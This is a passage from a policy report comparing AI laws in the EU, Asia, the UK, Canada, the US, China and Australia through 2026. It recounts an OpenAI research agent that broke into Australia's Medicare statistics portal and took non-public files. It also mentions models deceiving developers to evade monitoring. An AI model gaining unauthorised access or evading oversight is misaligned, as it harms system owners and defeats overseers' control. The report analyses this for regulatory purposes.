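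A model that a company uses only internally is harder to classify. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption as ending once a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it, but acknowledges some uncertainty for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says internal use can bring a model under the act if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

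The exemption doesn't cover tests in "real world conditions". The act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody planned the break-ins, so they don't fit that definition, even though the agents broke into working companies.

The exemption made sense for most products, since a faulty hiring tool doesn't harm applicants while it is still in the laboratory. But an agent with an internet connection can do damage before anyone decides to sell it. If the lawyers are right, legislators again failed to foresee how the technology would cause harm, and the EU may have to amend the act after another incident.

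Timing may also be a problem, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, when the duties applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines for breaking them.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes the AI industry, for example by supporting data centres and training. The rest imposes three kinds of duties on companies that develop AI or offer products that use it.

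The broadest duty is to tell people in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. Companies must also label AI-generated content, and make the label obvious on realistic deepfakes. High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed fields, such as health care, hiring, lending and nuclear power. A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, have people oversee it, keep records and, as far as is technically possible, explain its results.

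The last set of duties applies to developers of the largest models, who must find and reduce risks throughout the system's life, keep a process for dealing with safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they comply. These duties cover only systems that are trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that meet further criteria on how advanced and risky they are. A model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the EU's extra duties but not Korea's.

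Foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if they pass any of several thresholds. These include worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly US$700 million), Korean revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or a daily average of a million Korean users. The EU also makes foreign developers of general-purpose models appoint a representative. Australia could easily copy this requirement, which gives a regulator someone to contact, and to penalise, when the company is overseas.

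The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about US$20,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, or ignoring an order from the ministry. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to comply. The largest EU fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be tens of thousands of times bigger.

The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing even these fines, and said that in the meantime it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. This rules out fines before late January 2027 and means that the Korean act, like the EU's high-risk rules, has so far produced little evidence about whether enforcement works.

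Korean civil society groups object instead to whom the act protects. The act treats a hospital or bank that uses an AI product as a "user" to whom the supplier owes duties, but gives much less protection to the patient or borrower whom the AI assesses. Australia's guardrail 7 would have given a job applicant more help by letting her challenge a result.

### Japan's act without penalties

Japan's parliament passed an AI act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. The act set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan, which the cabinet approved that December.

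Companies have hardly any duties under the act. They should try to use AI to become more efficient, and they must cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance and advice. It can't fine them under the act, although officials have said they could publicly name the worst offenders.

Japan relies on its existing laws for punishment, including those on crime, copyright and personal data. Its AI statute is general because it covers the whole economy, but Japan's approach is closer to Australia's National AI Plan than to the EU's. When Grok was producing sexual deepfakes, for example, the Japanese government asked X to improve its safeguards.

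Advice may have more effect in Japan than elsewhere, because large companies there often follow official guidance to protect their relations with ministries. Overseas AI developers may not feel the same pressure.

### The three acts compared

| Law | Main duties | Who has them | Maximum sanction | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, banned uses | Don't sell or use the system | Developers and deployers | €35 million or 7% of turnover | February 2025; nudification ban December 2026 |
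| EU, general-purpose models | Document the model; above 10^25 operations, also evaluate it, reduce risks, report incidents and secure it | Developers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk uses | Manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight | Developers and deployers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| South Korea | Tell users about AI; manage the risks of high-impact uses and of models above 10^26 operations | Companies that develop AI or offer products that use it | 30 million won | January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
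| Japan | Cooperate with the government | Companies that develop or use AI | None | September 2025 |

Suppose an AI agent from a large American developer broke into a health database in each place. In the EU, the developer would have to report the incident, and the AI Office could demand documents, examine the model and impose a large fine, unless the research exemption applied. In South Korea, a developer over the threshold should already have a process for handling such incidents. The ministry could order it to fix the problem and, after the grace period, impose a small fine if it refused. In Japan, officials could investigate and give advice.

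All three governments could also use their ordinary laws on hacking and personal data. The break-in would be just as serious in each place, so the differences come from what each parliament put in its act. It is therefore hard to judge how strict a law is just because it is called a general AI act.

### Compliance costs and innovation

The best-known figures for the cost of the EU's act are forecasts from 2021. Consultants working for the Commission estimated that compliance could raise the cost of a high-risk system by up to about 17%, and expected roughly a tenth of AI systems to be high-risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, used their work to predict that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%.

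Some of the consultants objected that the 17% was an upper limit for high-risk systems from companies that had none of the required practices in place. A medical software firm that already tests its products and keeps records would pay less. Neither side could measure real costs because the act was still a draft, which did not yet have rules for general-purpose models.

In late 2022 the German initiative appliedAI and its partners asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft EU AI Act. About a third thought their products would be high-risk, half expected the act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. The survey is useful evidence of what businesses expected, but it may overstate the act's effects, because start-ups worried about the act had more reason to respond and those considering leaving may not do so.

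Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the AI Basic Act took effect and found that only about 2% had a proper plan for complying. That could mean the law is burdensome, or that small companies don't hurry to prepare for a US$20,000 fine that won't be imposed for a year.

According to its omnibus proposal, the European Commission first held a public consultation, a "reality check" with affected organisations, and a panel of small and medium-sized businesses. Participants described real obstacles, including the missing standards. But they weren't a random sample, and they couldn't observe how much investment Europe would have attracted without the act.

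A better study would compare companies just covered by the rules with similar companies just outside them, before and after the rules take effect. Researchers could do this for hiring software from December 2027, for example by comparing new tools with older ones that the act doesn't cover. They would have to allow for firms that release products early to avoid the rules. The Commission could also publish what developers spend on evaluating models with systemic risk and what dangers they find.

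## Governing without a general AI act: the UK, Canada, the US and China

The UK, Canada, the US and China have no general AI act, but a developer faces a different situation in each. The British government has asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles and keeps postponing a law on frontier models. Canada's government tried to pass a general act and failed. California and New York have put advance duties on frontier developers, while the US federal government has held back particular models without a statute written for that purpose. China has issued binding rules, each for one kind of AI service or content.

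### Britain's principles and its missing bill

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government asked regulators to follow five principles for AI. Systems should be safe and secure, companies should be open about how those systems work, outcomes should be fair, somebody should be accountable, and people should be able to challenge harmful decisions. The principles have no legal force of their own, so each regulator applies them through the laws it already enforces. According to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), those laws cover data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety.

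This works well when a regulator has a suitable law. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited companies that make AI recruitment tools and found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all in full. But no British regulator has the job of examining a general-purpose model before release, the same gap Australia's industry department found in 2024.

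Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to fill this gap with binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise that July. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. Ministers delayed the bill in 2025, reportedly at first to stay close to the Trump administration and later to widen it to cover copyright.

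The UK government still hadn't settled its position in autumn 2026. In September a spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". In October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. That month ministers also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies are based.

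By December ministers hoped to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to establish common standards before introducing an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. He added that such a law was "not something any one country could pass", according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

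Reynolds is right that access to models is fragile, as the American order against Anthropic showed in June. But that order had nothing to do with British law, so it doesn't show that a British testing duty would make companies leave. The claim that no country can act alone is even weaker. California has passed a law on frontier models, though it helps that many of the leading labs are based there. The clause in the cyber bill also rests on the assumption that Britain can regulate foreign AI companies by itself.

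Meanwhile the government relies on the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models, sometimes before release, and have the money and skill to find real problems, such as ways around GPT-5's refusals. But they need developers' consent. The institute can't demand a model, order a company to fix one or stop a release, and a developer that expected bad results could decline to take part. The October clause might give the government some of these powers, but it falls far short of the frontier bill that Labour promised.

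### Canada's lost act

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, known as AIDA, would have been a general act. The government introduced it in June 2022 as one part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote privacy law for businesses. AIDA was mainly about "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to:

- assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results
- monitor whether its precautions worked
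- publish a plain description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to

A court could have fined a company that broke these rules up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The most serious offences would have carried prison sentences and larger fines.

The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of parliament had to judge the bill without knowing which products it covered. Critics also complained that the government had consulted too little and that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also enforce the law. In November 2023 the minister proposed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring and health care, and separate duties for general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had come out five months after the government introduced the bill, so Canada, like the EU, was trying to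 add general-purpose models to a draft that officials had written without them.

A committee began reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause in 2024, but it had not reached AIDA by 6 January 2025, when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced that he would resign and ended the parliamentary session. The bill lapsed as a result. The timing was unlucky, but AIDA had been before Parliament for two and a half years, and the government could have saved time by defining AIDA's main term at the start. The bill's privacy reforms lapsed too, although they didn't depend on AIDA. Australia's nudify power was also slowed by being part of a larger reform, so putting a narrow change in a big bill is risky under either approach.

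The next government didn't bring AIDA back. Canada kept a small AI safety institute and a voluntary code for companies that make generative AI. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would put less emphasis on regulation. The government became more active in June 2026. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists an AI strategy, a bill to make social media platforms ban children under 16, and a long-awaited privacy bill.

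Canada's Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Ridder (2026) interviewed two experts who welcomed the bill with reservations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, said its effect would depend heavily on details the government had yet to work out. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wanted it to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

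In September Solomon confirmed that Canada would have a digital regulator "with teeth" (Nichols 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). When reporters asked him about AI safety a week later, he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Canada has therefore moved from a general bill to a narrower one. A duty on chatbot companies would cover OpenAI when it runs ChatGPT, but probably not a developer that only supplies models to other businesses.

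### California and New York

American states have done more to regulate the developers themselves. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an ambitious bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them over such harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, state lawmakers then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over the bill. Newsom signed the more modest SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December.

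| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Annual revenue above US$500 million | Annual revenue above US$500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |
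| Maximum penalty | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Roughly, these are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion of damage, in one incident. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. If an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

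Under SB 53, as under the EU's code of practice, the developer largely decides how careful to be. But once it has published its safety framework, it is legally required to follow it, and California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks of this kind in American state laws and abroad.

The state laws have a gap in incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that their definitions of a "critical safety incident" generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Without such harm or deception, a developer whose AI agent broke into a health database and read the records, as OpenAI's did in Australia, might have nothing to report, however short the deadline.

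The penalties are also small for the companies concerned. US$1 million is 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in US$20 billion a year, so the laws depend more on embarrassment than on fines. Embarrassment may be enough to make a company comply if it has business customers to reassure. But a year after SB 53 passed, its effect still depended on choices California was making about how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a second Carnegie Endowment report, says those choices will have consequences well outside the state.

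SB 53 and the RAISE Act are good examples of advance duties without a general act. They don't cover an employer's hiring tool or a bank's credit model, and a developer can work out fairly easily whether they apply. Their main legal risk comes from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 members of Congress published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

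### The voluntary federal framework

The Trump administration's view of frontier models changed in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and a preview version found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to decide which models it covers. They also had to design a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

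Developers that opted in would also let these agencies help choose which outside partners got a model early. Axios reported in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that the order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that had been testing models since the Biden administration. Trump stated in the order that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that he would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress to impose licensing, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried without it.

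Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used an existing law for a different purpose when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so a company with a public product would need to know every user's nationality. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone and restored them on 1 July.

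On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. According to RANE (2026), a political risk analysis company, OpenAI said it didn't think such an arrangement should become standard practice in the long run. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Trump administration finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that only a select group of companies would know the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

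More voluntary arrangements followed. In late September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. In October, a White House task force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

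### Licensing by discretion

Critics say these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step creates one, but that punishing one company made the "voluntary" framework hard for others to refuse. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made much the same argument in June. Its author had predicted the outcome when Trump signed the order.

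Under ordinary licensing, as with medicines, a company needs permission before it sells a product. The government intervened two days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so that case is more like a product recall. OpenAI's case fits licensing much better, because the company showed officials its models before launch, limited the release at their request, and launched broadly after they agreed. No law made OpenAI wait, but it had just seen the government intervene against Anthropic, a competitor.

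These are still only two cases in one summer, and OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, including its work for the Defense Department. "Licensing" fairly describes how the government treated GPT-5.6, but nobody outside the process can tell how regularly officials have approved or delayed models since.

It is harder to show that the lack of an AI statute caused this. Britain and Canada have no such statute either, and neither government has controlled the release of models. The American government had a powerful export control law, a new danger that alarmed it, and most of the leading developers within its jurisdiction. It could have used export controls even if Congress had passed an AI act, unless the act prevented it. Its dispute with Anthropic may have mattered too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may not have been seriously frightened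 by the model and may have wanted to punish a company that had resisted some military uses of its AI.

The lack of a statute explains the lack of procedure. A licensing law would normally set the standard a model has to meet, a deadline for the government's decision, and a process for appeal. The export control statute offers little help, because Congress exempted decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies, though a company could still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as officials must disclose what they have done and courts can review it.

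Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists some of what outsiders don't know about the framework, such as which models it covers and who may read it. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources don't independently support the licensing claim. Another of his questions is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute and Australia's institute both need early access to American models. If the secret terms restrict sharing, they could limit what both institutes can test.

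Secrecy also harms companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that creates major uncertainty. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Opponents of an AI act usually attribute these problems to legislation, but here the government caused them without passing any.

### Three proposals in Congress

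By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference from the others |
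|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government staff inside AI companies | Makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

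Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. A statute would therefore not necessarily end licensing, but it would let Congress decide how licensing works and give companies a text to rely on. SAFE has the strictest rules. Most would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

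The proposals have changed quickly. The Great American AI Act was nearly 300 pages long and drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a shorter bill on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party. According to a later post by the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws, but only SAFE still has a Republican backer.

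Pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. For now, a frontier developer in the United States has binding duties under state law and has an unpublished arrangement with the White House.

### China's narrow rules

China also has no general AI act, but it has regulated AI in advance for longer than any of the others. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led work on a series of rules for particular uses:

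| Subject | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users turn off personalised recommendations; don't use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly; register influential algorithms |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes; tell users to get a person's consent before altering their face or voice |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; prevent banned content; pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion |
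| Labelling | September 2025 | Put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file |

China regulates AI gap by gap, but its rules impose duties on companies before any harm occurs. The rules also build on each other. The regulator created a registry for recommendation algorithms in 2022, then used it for synthetic media and generative AI. Each new rule could be fairly short because officials already had a way to collect information from companies.

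Officials can also correct a draft quickly. In April 2023 the regulator proposed that generative AI companies should guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which no developer could have done. Under the final version, three months later, they only had to take effective measures to improve it. The final version also exempted research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A lab could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without having to comply.

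That exemption reflects the rules' main purpose. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that threatens state power. Safety testing, as Britain's institute uses the term, has been a smaller concern. A company formally files its model with the regulator, but in practice it waits for approval before a public launch. The James Madison Institute, an American group that favours small government, says China's government has a veto over which AI products people can use, and warns that checking models before release could give the White House similar power. The comparison is useful up to a point, although Chinese companies can at least read the rules officials base their decisions on.

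China's government has considered a general AI law for years. One appeared in the State Council's legislative plans in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2025, and legal scholars have written several unofficial drafts. In July 2026, China Daily published *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars about China's intention to speed up AI legislation. In November, after a briefing by the state planning agency, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no dedicated national AI law, but that work on a basic, comprehensive one would move faster.

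Three days after the briefing, China's lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). They also passed laws on corruption and Antarctic activities, but no general AI law. If they do pass one, it will probably combine many duties that companies already have. China may prove to be a case of a government using narrow rules to learn what works before it writes a general act.

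### Speed, coverage, certainty and correction

China's rules on generative AI took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT came out. California's SB 53 took 37 months, and New York's RAISE Act will have taken 49. Britain and Canada still have no binding duties specifically for developers of general-purpose models. China moved faster partly because its regulator can issue rules without a vote in the legislature. It was also trying to control public content, a different problem from the one California addressed. The American export controls were faster than any of these, but they dealt with two models and set no rule for later ones.

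SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover model developers best. They apply to a company that builds a very large model even if it sells only to other businesses. SB 53 also covers risks from internal use, while the EU's research exemption has caused doubt about whether EU law does. Both US laws miss a smaller company that makes a dangerous model with less computing power. China's rules cover many more companies but mostly apply only to services offered to the public. In the US federal framework, officials decide what is covered.

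Legal certainty is also greatest in California, where a developer can estimate its computation, check its revenue and read its deadlines. A developer in China can read the rules but can't easily predict how officials will judge its filing. Existing law in Britain is fairly stable, but in the autumn of 2026 ministers sought new powers over foreign AI companies and then argued that no country could pass an AI law alone, which makes it hard for companies to plan. An American developer about to release a frontier model may have even less certainty, because the federal framework that could delay the release is secret.

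Of these arrangements, discretion makes decisions easiest to reverse. Anthropic's models were available again after 19 days, whereas the EU took about eight months to amend its AI Act. But the same officials imposed and lifted the restriction on Anthropic, and without published criteria nobody else could judge whether either decision was right. New York's process was slower and more open. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated amendments that cut the maximum penalty from US$30 million to US$3 million and brought the law closer to California's. People could see what had changed and who had agreed to it, whether or not the amendments improved the law.

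## Australia's return to mandatory rules in 2026

In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, distinguished between the everyday harms of AI, such as a shopping app overcharging a customer, and the risks of frontier models, such as an agent escaping its developer's control. The government's announcements that month did far more to address everyday harms than frontier risks. It proposed binding safety duties for frontier developers only in November, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website.

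Even the July announcements were a change of direction. The Australian Government's reply to the Senate's AI committee, tabled on 1 April, still treated existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

### Standards for data centres and training

Anthony Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. The law firm Clayton Utz, in its briefing *From Principles to Power Points*, read the speech as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

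Most of those conditions concerned data centres. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a legal obligation on large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, so that households wouldn't pay for it through their bills. Data centres would also have to use water efficiently and cut their power use when the grid was under strain. The other main subject was copyright. No company was to train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control, and Albanese ruled out any copyright waiver for AI firms, according to expert reactions collected by Scimex. The government also planned to treat AI as a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and national security, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) noted.

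The new Office of AI had to turn all this into a bill. It sits in the Prime Minister's department, so it has a better chance of getting other ministers to cooperate than the industry department had. But the Prime Minister's department also asked it to help "unlock AI training in Australia". The same officials are writing rules for AI companies and trying to attract them, which was one of the complaints about Canada's failed act.

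The timetable for legislating the standards was uncertain. The ministers said in their release that they expected the standards to be legislated early in 2027, but Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the bill would be introduced then. A contested bill can take many months to pass after it is introduced.

PM&C's September consultation paper, *Getting it right*, included incident reporting among its conditions on frontier training, so the idea was already in the government's plans before November. However, a condition on companies that train models in Australia has little effect on a lab that trains them in the United States.

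### Five streams for everyday harms

About a week after the speech, six ministers published a separate list of safety priorities. Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, divided the work like this:

| Stream | What ministers promised | Lead minister |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Legislate a duty to build in safety and deal with potential harm beforehand | Communications |
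| Privacy | Consult on a second round of reforms | Attorney-General |
| Workplace | Pursue AI safety through a forum of government, employers and unions | Employment |
| Consumer law | Examine options on surveillance pricing and on purchases by AI agents | Assistant minister for competition |
| Government decisions | Develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies | Attorney-General |

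Only the first stream promised a new law, and only that stream has produced one so far. Once the digital duty of care starts in late 2027, eSafety won't need a law about chatbots to act against a platform whose chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

Fraser welcomed the renewed energy but questioned, with reason, whether the five streams were coherent. An AI agent booking a hotel might, for example, tell the hotel the customer's income, and the hotel might then charge her more. This is surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set an individual price. The communications minister might be responsible for the agent, the Attorney-General for the data and the competition minister for the price, and each could reasonably expect another to deal with the problem.

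Overlapping laws aren't necessarily a fault, because the customer may be better off with three possible claims than with one. The bigger problem was that none of the five streams required a developer to test a frontier model, control what it did during development or tell anyone when it escaped. The digital duty of care probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach either, because the agent wasn't part of any service OpenAI offered to the public.

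### The breach of the Medicare portal

The breach happened on 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on the company's public models, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, and took both public and non-public files.

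The direct harm was small. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since been made public, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the weakness in the portal was still there when Services Australia confirmed it in mid-September, nearly three months later, and someone malicious could have found it at any time.

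The delay had several parts:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (Australian time) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
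| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The first 54 days therefore reflect a failure of monitoring more than of honesty. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew about the incident by then. It then sent its report to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

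The government also lost time, because the news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator until nine days after the email. Officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

It was unclear whether any of this was a crime. Some Australian AI experts called on the government to prosecute OpenAI. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

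### The rapid review

The government first responded by telling departments, at the end of September, to urgently review the security of outdated systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). It also ordered a rapid review of the incident. PM&C ran the review with several agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence, and Services Australia itself (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

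On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has since become public. It found both the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later engagement constructive.

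PM&C was also fairly critical of the government. Agencies had good procedures for malicious attacks, but those procedures weren't designed for an AI agent that broke in while doing research. Officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. PM&C expected more incidents and wanted regulation to create incentives for safety as strong as the commercial incentives to build capable models quickly.

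The recommendations cover relations with AI companies, reporting and regulation, the handling of incidents, and the government's own security. Under them, the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, which should cover cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, where a model does something its developer didn't intend. The government should also explore staff exchanges with frontier AI companies to learn more about their models. These exchanges could teach officials a great deal, but an official who hopes to work at a lab, or has just come from one, may be reluctant to punish it.

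### The six duties

On the same day Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They are separate from the review's recommendations, though the two overlap. Combining the accounts of EconoTimes and So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, a company would have to:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
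2. identify and reduce serious risks from its models
3. report incidents to the government quickly
4. allow independent assessment of its models
5. publish and maintain a framework for safety and security
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant penalties". The government did not specify the size of the penalties or estimate the cost of compliance. It promised further consultation and intends to include the duties in the bill it had already planned for the Australian Standards for AI.

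The size of the penalty matters most for the reporting duty, because often only the developer knows that anything has happened. Suppose a company expects to lose A$20 million in business if it admits a breach, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out if it doesn't. The fine for concealment would have to exceed A$200 million to make reporting cheaper. On those figures, the A$49.5 million maximum that eSafety can seek would be too low. Protecting staff who report problems, as California's law does, would help by raising the chance of discovery.

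### What each duty would have changed

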